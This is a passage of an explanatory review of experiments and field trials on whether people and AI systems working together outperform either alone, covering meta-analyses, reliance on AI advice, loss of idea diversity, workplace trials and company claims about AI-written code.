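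Even complete records couldn't show whether adding another discipline to a team improves its work, because able scientists may find it easier to recruit partners from other fields, and some questions need several disciplines whoever works on them. Researchers have therefore looked for events that change a team by accident. Xavier Jaravel and colleagues (2018) found that when an inventor died young, their co-inventors' citation-weighted patents were 15% lower eight years later. The loss was concentrated in close, long-standing partnerships. So established collaborators are hard to replace, but the study doesn't show whether this is because they had different skills or had learnt to work together.

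Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing the effect of differences in knowledge. At a medical research symposium, they randomly varied which scientists had the chance to talk to one another, then followed 15,817 pairs for six years. Scientists who talked wrote more papers together if their interests partly overlapped. This fits Lazear's argument about teammates. But the researchers did not assign scientists to teams or compare their joint papers with what each scientist would have written alone.

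## Experiments with people and AI working together

People and AI systems seem well suited to working together because they can differ in both information and ability, which Hemmer and colleagues identify as the two sources of complementarity. In the photograph study by Steyvers and colleagues, people's errors overlapped less with a machine's than with other people's.

To find out whether people and AI do better together than either does alone, an experiment needs three arms: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Without the AI-alone arm, readers can mistake an improvement over people alone for an improvement over both. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases. They were right 75% of the time with conventional resources. With an AI system, they were right 82% of the time when they gave an opinion first and 85% when the AI did. The AI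 alone was right 90% of the time. The trial therefore found augmentation (the pairs did better than people alone) without synergy (they did not do better than the AI alone), although the gap between the AI and the pairs was not statistically significant.

If a trial doesn't test the AI alone, readers can also underestimate how good it is. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% without it. But the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

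### Two meta-analyses

*AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% CI 0.45 to 0.61). Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. In the 171 effect sizes from those experiments, people with AI did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18).

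AI agents did nearly all the work of this meta-analysis. They started from 1,759 records and collected 15,495 by following citations to and from every paper they accepted. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading full texts. They then extracted the results and calculated the averages. The agents repeat the process on a schedule, so the published figures change as new studies appear.

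Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had Claude Fable 5.1 audit the work of the OpenAI models that ran the search. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full texts. The disagreements about full texts arose because it couldn't open the article. Claude found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers it checked. These audits are small, and models from different companies may make the same mistakes, so Claude could have missed some of the OpenAI models' errors.

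The negative result for synergy is fairly robust. Eight of the 54 experiments were outliers, and without them the estimate shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant. The estimate for augmentation may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can appear when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

Results varied widely between the studies behind both averages. About 93% of the variation (the I² statistic) reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling, so an average of −0.35 doesn't imply that a particular team will do worse by working with AI.

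The same researchers had found a similar pattern in older systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, all of which also tested AI alone. Most of the AI was not generative. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second result depended a lot on the task and on whether the people or the AI were stronger.

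| Experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis | g against the better party |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing among given options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19, not significant |
| Subtasks assigned in advance | 0.22, not significant |

People gained from the AI's help when they were better at the task than the AI, but made its results worse when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

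They illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. People working with the AI were right on 69% of the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and on 90% of the birds, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

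A rough calculation supports the explanation. If people's errors were independent of the AI's and they kept every answer on which they agreed with it, they must have chosen correctly in about 60% of disagreements on the reviews and 86% on the birds. To match whichever was more accurate alone, the people or the AI, they needed 69% and 61%. The required rate was only slightly higher for the reviews, so the results differed mainly because people chose better on the birds.

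If this pattern holds, synergy should become rarer as AI overtakes people on more tasks. The average in the later meta-analysis is lower, but the two meta-analyses have overlapping confidence intervals and cover different tasks.

### Dividing the task with an AI system

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both answered the whole question, so they had to combine judgements rather than divide the work. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. The 2026 meta-analysis found more synergy (p = 0.031) and more augmentation (p = 0.005) when the person and the AI divided the labour in some way.

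This fits the theory of comparative advantage, but it doesn't show that dividing the work caused the gain. Experimenters who divided a task may have chosen tasks that suit division, or AI systems with obvious strengths. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature in a separate analysis, so the gain could be due to another feature that tends to accompany divided work.

They also didn't correct for the number of features they tested. If someone tests ten unrelated features that have no effect, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.031 or lower is 27%. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore present these findings as ideas for new experiments. To test this one, researchers would have to randomly assign people either to divide a task with the AI or to do all of the same task with the AI's advice.

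### Too much trust and too little

People can follow an AI system when it is wrong (over-reliance) or ignore it when it is right (under-reliance). *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured both in ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrests.

People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases, and they mostly kept their own answer whether or not it was correct. They kept it in 80% of the disagreements in which they were right and the AI was wrong, and in 66% of those in which the AI was right, so they were only slightly more likely to reject bad advice than good advice.

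The AI was right in more of the disagreements (21% of all cases) than the person was (13%). People settled only about half of the disagreements correctly, but would have settled 62% correctly by always following the AI.

Berger and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require people to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI system answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers simulated this procedure by combining judgements that people had made without AI. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

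The second person supported the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which the AI was right, but rejected it in only 47% of those in which it was wrong. These figures imply that the second person settled about 62% of disagreements correctly, no more than always following the AI would have. The procedure is a better way of keeping people involved than giving them advice, but on average it seems to perform little better than the AI.

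The procedure also needs a competent second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior experts as tiebreakers, because these experts would see only the disputed cases. The procedure did worse than advice with explanations in three of sixteen comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people alone detected only 51% of the time.

### Whether experiments let people learn

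People can hardly know when to trust an AI system if they never find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this makes the 2024 meta-analysis too pessimistic. In a reanalysis first posted in December 2025, they recorded how much opportunity each experiment in the meta-analysis's 74 papers gave people to learn.

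The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, in which people had no practice and were not shown the correct answers. People received feedback on the outcome in only ten of the 74 papers. The table compares people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone, using the effect sizes from the original meta-analysis.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | g | 95% credible interval |
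|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback was associated with better results mainly when the AI also explained its answers. This is possibly because an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and people who learn the outcome can find out which kinds of explanation to believe.

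The evidence for this is still limited. Neither estimate with feedback clearly differs from zero, and the one for feedback with explanations is based on 24 effect sizes. None of the experiments varied whether people received feedback, so those that gave it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding the other features recorded in the original meta-analysis to their model one at a time. The direction of the results stayed the same, but this check can't rule out the influence of features that nobody recorded.

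*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, gave participants AI assistance during training, during the task, during both or not at all. Participants who had AI only in training were 3.2 percentage points more accurate than those who never had it. The difference was 7.7 points for those who had AI only in the task and 13.5 points for those who had it in both.

People who trained with the AI therefore learned something about diagnosis that they could use without it. They may also have learned how to use the AI, because the gain from having it at both stages exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 2.6 points. But each comparison has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so this excess could be due to chance. The comparisons measure augmentation, not synergy.

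The reanalysis is a good reason not to treat the negative average as a fixed limit on what people and AI can do together. Whether the reanalysis applies to a workplace depends on how soon people there learn the outcome. Someone who forecasts next week's sales soon finds out whether they or the AI was right. A radiologist may not learn for months whether a patient had cancer, so an experiment without feedback may be quite realistic for radiologists.

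### Ordering stock with an AI system

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found synergy in a game that gives people constant feedback. In each round, 69 participants in a classroom experiment decided how much of a fashion product to order, then saw the actual demand. Ordering too little loses sales, and ordering too much incurs storage costs. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever storing unsold stock.

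A standard formula from operations research recommended an order in every round. Each participant played with three products, each under a different arrangement. The researchers also ran the formula and the language model without people.

| Who decided | What they had to go on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | past demand | 0.38 |
| Person | the formula's recommendation | 0.47 |
| Language model | the formula's recommendation | 0.48 |
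| Person | recommendations from the formula and the model, with the model's reasons | 0.53 |
| Language model | the formula's recommendation and a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.46 |

In the main comparison, people working with the language model scored 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the two alone, a gain of about 10%. Even the person working alone had the formula's help, as did the model, so the study measures what each adds to an existing tool. People helped only when they made the final decision. When they instead gave the model occasional guidance, it did no better than without them.

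Participants contributed most where the model had failed to account for something. Some orders for one product never arrived, but the formula still counted them as in transit. The model only sometimes accounted for this, and participants corrected for it by ordering more. They also adjusted orders of a blazer for the season and reacted to sudden changes in demand. The model could do all of these things too, so participants and the model had similar skills but made mistakes at different times.

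A higher average doesn't prove that any pair achieved synergy. Suppose an AI system scores 50, half the people would score 30 alone and the other half 70. If the weaker people copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average is 60. That is higher than the 50 that both the AI and the average person score alone, but no pair has done better than its better member. Any study that compares only averages has this problem, including those in the meta-analyses.

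Baek and colleagues couldn't measure each person's gain, because nobody played the same product twice. They proved a lower bound on the share of people who gained. Let a be the better of a person's score alone and the AI's score, and b the person's score with the AI. For any threshold t,

share of people who gained ≥ share with a ≤ t − share with b ≤ t.

For example, if 80% of people would score 0.5 or less with the better single party, but only 20% score that low with the AI, at least 60% must have gained. The highest such lower bound was 60% for one product, 30% for another and 36% for the third. But with only about twenty people per product and arrangement, chance would produce some gap even if nobody gained. The average individual gain was clearly positive for only one of the three products, and slightly negative for another.

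### Combining doctors' and language models' diagnoses

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found synergy without having people and AI interact. They took 2,133 written cases from an online platform on which physicians had given 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for each case.

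The researchers translated all the answers into standard medical terms, so that different names for the same disease counted together. Each diagnosis received one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate the physician or model had been on other cases. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model lists the clot and then heart failure. With equal weights, the clot ranks first with 1.5 points, against 1 for pneumonia and 0.5 for heart failure.

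One physician and one model together were more accurate than either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Mixed groups also did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they usually named different diseases, so combining their answers rarely gave a wrong diagnosis the highest total score.

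A formula combined these answers, so the study doesn't show that a doctor who read the model's list would have used it equally well. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over very common or very difficult ones. Adding physicians helped the best model least, which suggests that today's much stronger models would gain less.

### What the successful experiments have in common

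In both the stock-ordering and the diagnosis studies, people were often right where the AI was wrong, and vice versa. Without such cases, people and AI gain little by working together. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), people working with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but by only about 3% to 4%, partly because there were few cases that only the person or only the AI could get right.

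The decisions in both studies also used past outcomes. The players saw how much had sold after every order, and the diagnosis formula learned its weights from cases with known answers. This fits the argument about feedback, although two studies can't establish it. Neither result required people to be better than the AI, since the AI scored slightly higher alone in the stock game and most of the diagnosis models outperformed the average physician. But the AI in both studies still made enough mistakes for people to correct, which may not have been true in the trial where the AI scored 90%.

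### Skill at working with AI

Some people may be better than others at working with AI, regardless of how well they perform alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested this on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models.

People working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16. They call these gains synergy, but gains over people working alone are augmentation. With either model, the pairs also outperformed whichever of the two did better alone, which is synergy in the stricter sense.

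The researchers used item response theory to separate the two kinds of ability. In this method from educational testing, the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. They estimated each person's ability alone and with AI separately, which predicted people's answers better than a single ability did. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so people who did better alone tended to do better with AI, but only modestly.

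The two abilities may be less distinct than that figure suggests, because most people answered only three questions alone, too few to measure ability well. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64, though much of the variation in how well people worked with AI was still unrelated to how well they worked alone.

People with lower ability gained more from AI, partly because they had more room to improve. The variance in ability was 59% lower with AI than without. Employers who select people by testing them without AI may therefore give too much weight to differences that matter less once everyone has it.

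Riedl and Weidmann think good collaborators keep track of what the AI knows and can do, an ability related to what psychologists call theory of mind. They had language models rate people's messages for signs of this ability. People whose messages were rated higher got better results with AI, but not clearly better results alone. However, the ratings come from the same kind of messages that the AI answered, and a clear message may get a better answer whether or not its writer thought about the AI's knowledge. The study also didn't train anyone in this skill, so it can't show that teaching it would help.

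Conversation may matter as well. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone when they could converse with it. But when Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice but couldn't reply, they found that people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. This over-reliance is compatible with the stubbornness that Berger and colleagues measured, because people can reject most bad advice and still accept enough of it to lower their accuracy. The experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference.

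### When everyone uses the same AI

All these experiments test how well one person does with AI. In a team, several people may consult the same system, and their work can then become more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had used AI, but those stories also resembled one another more.

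Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined six results from 1,017 participants and also found that ideas were much less diverse when people had help from AI (g = −0.86). *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) made 32 comparisons between AI conditions and people without AI, and found that product ideas were less diverse in the AI conditions every time. The effect also appeared in visual design. In an experiment described in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), people who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than people who used an image search or no aid.

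Researchers usually measure diversity by having a program turn each idea into a list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. This doesn't measure whether the missing ideas were good, and a narrower set can still be better if the AI mainly displaced bad ones.

A team can end up with fewer different ideas even when each member produces more. Suppose three people each think of ten ideas, with no overlap, so the team has 30. With AI they each produce twelve, but six of those come from the AI and are the same for everyone. The team now has only 6 + 3 × 6 = 24 different ideas.

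A shared AI can likewise make a team's average estimate less accurate even when it makes each member's estimate more accurate. Suppose five people's errors are independent and unbiased, each with an expected squared error of 100. The expected squared error of their average is 20. If the AI lowers each person's expected squared error to 60 but gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, the expected squared error of the average rises to 60 × (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 36.

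*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) provides some evidence from human forecasters that sharing a source of information makes people more likely to be wrong together. Pairs of teammates, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Pairs who had only received the same training were not wrong together more often than other pairs. The teams may not have been assigned at random, so teammates could have been alike from the start.

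*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of shared source, which many people consult privately. They may not realise that their colleagues' apparently independent opinions come from the same AI. How much their errors overlap depends on how often they follow it. People who are reluctant to change their minds waste good advice, but they also help to keep the team's judgements independent.

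Teams can preserve some diversity by having people think of their own ideas first. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. Without AI, the non-native speakers added more diversity to the group. When the AI supplied the ideas, everyone's metaphors became more alike, and the non-native speakers' extra contribution to diversity was no longer detectable. When the AI only refined people's own ideas, the diversity remained.

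However, the writers' individual ratings rose when the AI supplied the ideas, which gave them a reason to choose the option that was worse for the group. Non-native speakers who developed ideas with the AI in their first language were the exception, because this improved both their ratings and the group's diversity. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) also found that ideas were less diverse when the AI led the work or made suggestions than when people led.

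Mixed groups of people and AI agents may do well over a longer search. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups of AI agents started ahead of people on a creative task but became less varied over time. Mixed groups started lower but gradually improved and kept more of their variety.

Another option is to make the AI more varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes giving people ideas from AI personas with different characters. The metaphor experiment suggests that such personas can't replace a varied group of people. It used personas based on the participants' real backgrounds and three families of models, but every simulated group was less diverse than every human one.

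## Field trials and case reports of people working with AI

Unlike most laboratory experiments, field trials follow trained staff doing the kind of work they normally do, and often let them decide which tasks to give to the AI. These staff are more likely to have skills that complement the AI's, because they know things about their customers, products and colleagues that nobody has written down.

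Most workplace studies compare staff who have an AI tool with staff who don't, because an employer who has bought the tool wants to know whether staff do better with it. These studies rarely test the AI alone, so they can establish augmentation but not synergy.

One of the largest such studies followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, as *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The least skilled and experienced agents gained 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant had learned from text written by the company's best agents, so it probably passed some of their knowledge on to colleagues who lacked it, while the best agents had less to gain.

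Riva and colleagues also describe an evaluation by Shao and colleagues that did test the AI agent alone. The top quarter of workers outperformed it in 74% of comparisons, and the bottom quarter in 27%. But the evaluators ranked workers by these same results, so people who happened to do well counted as skilled. This would produce a gap even if all the workers were equally skilled.

### One person with AI, or two people without it

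The best-known field trial took place at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair combined someone from research and development (R&D) with someone from a commercial function, as the company's teams usually do in early product development.

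Participants spent a day online working on a real problem from their own business unit, such as a new product or its packaging. Those with AI had an hour's training and then used a tool built on GPT-4. Everyone listed five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Evaluators who didn't know how anyone had worked then scored the proposals for quality from 1 to 10.

The table gives average quality in standard deviations above that of people working alone without AI. The last column adds the published differences to that group's 5.8%.

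| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Quality | Share rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, using half the labour. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher on quality than pairs without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

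The trial may underestimate what a colleague can contribute, because most of the pairs barely knew each other and had one day together. The radio-assembly experiments suggest that people work better once they know who is good at what. The trial may also underestimate the AI, because participants had little experience with such tools and GPT-4 is much weaker than current models.

### Replacing expertise or raising general quality

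Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that AI replaced some of the expertise a colleague would provide. Without AI, R&D staff working alone proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff proposed more market-focused ones, but this difference largely disappeared with AI. Pairs without AI also tended to propose solutions that leaned clearly technical or clearly market-focused, perhaps because one member dominated, while pairs with AI more often proposed solutions between the two.

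But there is little sign that more balanced proposals were better, since quality scores didn't depend significantly on how technical a proposal was. A commercial employee can also use AI to write about engineering without getting the engineering right. Evaluators scored feasibility separately, and those scores didn't differ significantly between the four groups. This is only weak evidence that the AI lacked expertise, because adding a human R&D colleague didn't make proposals significantly more feasible either.

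The researchers also compare the AI's effect on individuals (0.37) with its effect on pairs (0.15). They suggest that about 40% of the individual gain came from help that pairs could also use, and 60% from the AI standing in for a colleague. They call this split indicative, but the evidence may be too weak to support even that. The two effects differ by about 0.23, with a standard error of roughly 0.17 based on the published figures, so the true difference could be zero. A second helper may also add less than the first simply because there is less left to improve.

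Experience with the task seems to have mattered more than the mix of professions. Pairs in which at least one member regularly developed new products scored 0.31 higher than comparable individuals. Pairs without such a member also combined R&D with commerce but scored only 0.02 higher, though this estimate is imprecise. AI raised the scores of similarly inexperienced people working alone by 0.32, perhaps by giving them guidance they would otherwise have needed from an experienced colleague.

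The trial therefore provides good evidence that AI raised general quality, but weaker evidence that it replaced a colleague's specialised knowledge. To separate these effects, researchers would also need to test pairs from the same profession, which would show how much of a colleague's value comes from working in a different one.

### Whether to keep the pair

Procter & Gamble cared most about outstanding proposals, because one successful product can be worth far more than many decent ones. Pairs with AI produced a top-10% proposal 15.0% of the time, about twice as often as individuals with AI, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Dell'Acqua and colleagues see this as a sign that human teamwork and AI work especially well together.

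However, a pair uses two people to write one proposal. If two people with AI worked separately and their chances were independent, at least one would produce a top-10% proposal 1 − (1 − 0.077)² = 14.8% of the time, almost as often as the pair (15.0%). The company would also get a second proposal, though it would have to recognise the better one. The chances might not be fully independent, because proposals written with AI resembled one another more. The case for keeping the pair is therefore weaker than it first appears.

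Colleagues may be more useful than AI for choosing among ideas. Pairs without AI picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. People may find it harder to judge ideas they didn't think of themselves, or the AI may have agreed with them too readily. Participants with AI still ended up with better ideas on average, because the AI had improved all five. A company could try using AI to help generate ideas and having colleagues choose among them without it, but the trial didn't test this.

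The study also didn't test the AI alone. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their proposals, so the AI might have scored nearly as well on its own.

### Making advertisements with a person or an AI agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recorded in more detail how people and AI divide work. They recruited 2,234 Americans online and randomly paired each with another participant or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human, but almost everyone with an AI partner guessed that it was AI.

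Teams of one person and an AI agent made 5.8 advertisements on average, compared with 7.7 for teams of two people. That is 50% more per person but 25% fewer per team. No one in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much of the higher output per person was due to the AI. Human pairs had to agree before submitting anything, a delay that a person working alone would also have avoided.

Independent raters scored the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Advertisements made with the AI agent scored 0.32 points higher for text but 0.14 points lower for images than those made by human pairs, and their texts were more alike. Human pairs could also generate images with Dall-E 3, so the trial compared working with an AI partner to working with a human one, rather than using AI to not using it.

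Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well in clicks, cost per click and time spent reading the report. Better text attracted more clicks, but the AI teams' advantage in text corresponded to only about 1% more clicks.

People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, with more instructions and planning and less small talk, and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. The AI wrote about 58% of the text, whereas a human partner by definition writes half on average. People who left more of the writing to the AI produced better text but not better images. They also submitted fewer advertisements, and their work was less varied.

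Messages about the task were associated with better advertisements in human-AI teams, but with fewer and worse ones in human pairs. In human pairs, social messages were associated with higher output. Managers may therefore be wrong to assume that good habits from human teamwork carry over to working with AI. But Ju and Aral didn't assign people to communicate in a particular way, so people who were already good at the task may also have given clearer instructions.

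These results suggest leaving more of the writing to the AI and more of the choice of images to people. But the experiment took place in October 2024, and a better image model could change that division.

### Matching the AI's personality to the person

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, used the 1,258 teams with an AI partner to test whether the AI's personality should suit the person's. They measured each participant's openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and instructed the AI to be high or low on each trait, with the levels chosen at random.

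The largest effects came from bad matches. Advertisements were 0.39 standard deviations worse when extraverted people worked with a conscientious agent, 0.29 worse when conscientious people worked with an agreeable one, and 0.26 worse when neurotic people worked with a conscientious one. In all three cases the agent questioned its partner slightly less, which may have let more poor ideas through. Some matches helped. For example, extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted agent.

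The experiment didn't deliberately match people with agents and compare the results with those from an ordinary AI agent. It is therefore better evidence that some combinations are worth avoiding than that personalised agents would outperform an ordinary one. All the agents used the same model, so they differed in manner rather than knowledge. No combination clearly affected how well people felt the team had worked together.

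### Dividing the work in software

In software, one person now sometimes directs many AI agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude rewrote the original 535,496 lines of code in 11 days under Sumner's supervision. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

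Sumner decided to translate the whole program at once and keep its structure, then spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. They tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting the rest. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at the same time. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed the mistakes they found. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, so they had no reason to share the first copy's assumptions.

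Sumner mostly watched for problems in the process and had Claude change its instructions, instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, the copies at first disturbed one another's unfinished work by using certain commands, so the new instructions banned those commands. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and fixing some 1,600 compilation errors took another 12 hours. Much of the remaining time went into making the program pass its tests.

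Willison (2026) reports that the computing would have cost about $165,000 at customer prices, and that Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since June, so people rely on the software. But the project was unusually well suited to this way of working, with two advantages that someone asking AI for an entirely new product would not have. Bun already had tests with about a million checks, which worked whatever language the program was written in, so the agents could check whether their code was right. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun and knew what to look for.

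Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. The account may still be accurate, but people are more likely to publish a success like this than a failed attempt, so it doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

### What company figures can establish

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI made 91% of its code changes, but that about 88% of all changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) explains that a change counted as fully autonomous if a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. A person may therefore have helped with some of the "autonomous" changes, and may have sent only three short messages for some of the rest.

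In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work. Leading a piece of research is different from completing a code change with few instructions, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has automated twice as much as Google DeepMind.

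Such figures are most useful for tracking one company over time, provided it keeps the same definition. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with developers reviewing it. A rise this large probably reflects a real change in how engineers work.

The figures don't show how much more the company achieves. Suppose engineers make 100 code changes a month, and AI then adds 900 small ones. AI now makes 90% of the changes, even though the engineers do as much as before and the added changes may have little value. The figures also don't compare people working with AI to AI working alone, so they can't show synergy.

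Nor does a large share of the work imply an equally large gain in speed. Huxiu applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slowest part of a job limits the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s),

where p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI can't speed up, and s is how many times faster AI makes the rest. If people need a fifth of the original time to decide what to do and check the results, and AI does the rest ten times faster, the project finishes 3.6 times sooner. Even an infinitely fast AI could only make it five times faster.

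A company's own statements can also seem to conflict. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true if they concern different periods or measures, but outsiders can't check this without the underlying data.

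### Centaurs, cyborgs and full delegation

People who can choose how to use AI divide the work in different ways. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) studied 244 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which brand a company should back and to write a memo to its chief executive. The study sorted the consultants into three groups based on nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI.

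| Way of working | Share of consultants | How they used the AI | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 14% | Gave it selected subtasks and controlled the rest | Most accurate, persuasive memos |
| Cyborg | 60% | Worked with it back and forth on every subtask | Less accurate than centaurs, persuasive memos |
| Self-automator | 27% | Handed over the whole job and changed little | Less accurate than centaurs, less persuasive memos |

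Centaurs, named after the creature that is half human and half horse, keep a clear line between their own work and the AI's, while cyborgs blend the two. Cyborgs often challenged the AI and asked it to check its work, but its replies sometimes persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. Centaurs did more of the analysis themselves, so they had something to compare the AI's answer with.

This supports giving the AI separate parts of a task when it is often wrong about the main question. But the consultants chose their own way of working, and only about 34 were centaurs. Those who already understood the problem may have felt less need to consult the AI and would have been more accurate anyway. A trial that randomly assigned people to the three ways of working would provide better evidence.

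The best way to split the work also depends on how good the AI is. If the AI had been right more often than the consultants, the self-automators might have been the most accurate group and would have spent the least time. Sumner's project resembled neither extreme, because Claude wrote all the code but Sumner controlled the process closely.

Delegating work to AI may leave people less skilled later. Candelon and colleagues report that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the subject and cyborgs learned to use AI, while self-automators learned neither. Riva and colleagues review experiments that support this concern. When 52 software developers learned a new programming library, those who had AI help later scored about 50% on a test taken without AI, compared with 67% for those who had learned without it. Among 133 patent lawyers who used AI for three months, senior lawyers did better on a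 later task without AI, but junior lawyers showed no average gain.

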